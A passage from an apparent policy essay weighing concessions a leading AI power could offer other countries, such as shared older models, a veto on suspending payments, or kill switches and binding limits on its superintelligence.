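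The hegemon keeps its lead and its newest models, and mainly gives up the power to do sudden damage. The copy is less useful if AI is advancing quickly. If ability doubles every three months, a year-old model is only a sixteenth as good as the newest, and the country loses about 169 of the original 180 if it is cut off without notice. The hegemon would then have to give up more, by sharing newer models, to provide the same protection.

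Recipients could also ask for a veto over one kind of decision. The hegemon would run its own research and defence, but could not suspend a country's payments or services unless a large majority of members agreed. A hegemon that never means to punish anyone would give up little by agreeing. One that refuses even this probably wants to keep the payments as a threat, which would be useful for recipients to know before signing. Like the fund of 4,000, the veto would make the money harder to withdraw without giving recipients any say over frontier AI.

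Other measures would be much larger concessions for the leader. A veto over its research could slow it down in an emergency, and a kill switch in its data centres would expose its hospitals and power grid to foreign governments. Building binding limits into its superintelligence could mean giving up military control permanently. None of the smaller concessions would stop its army or its hackers, so they would most help countries that mainly fear being cut off. A country that fears invasion would need one of the larger ones, and would have to get it while the leader still needed something in return.
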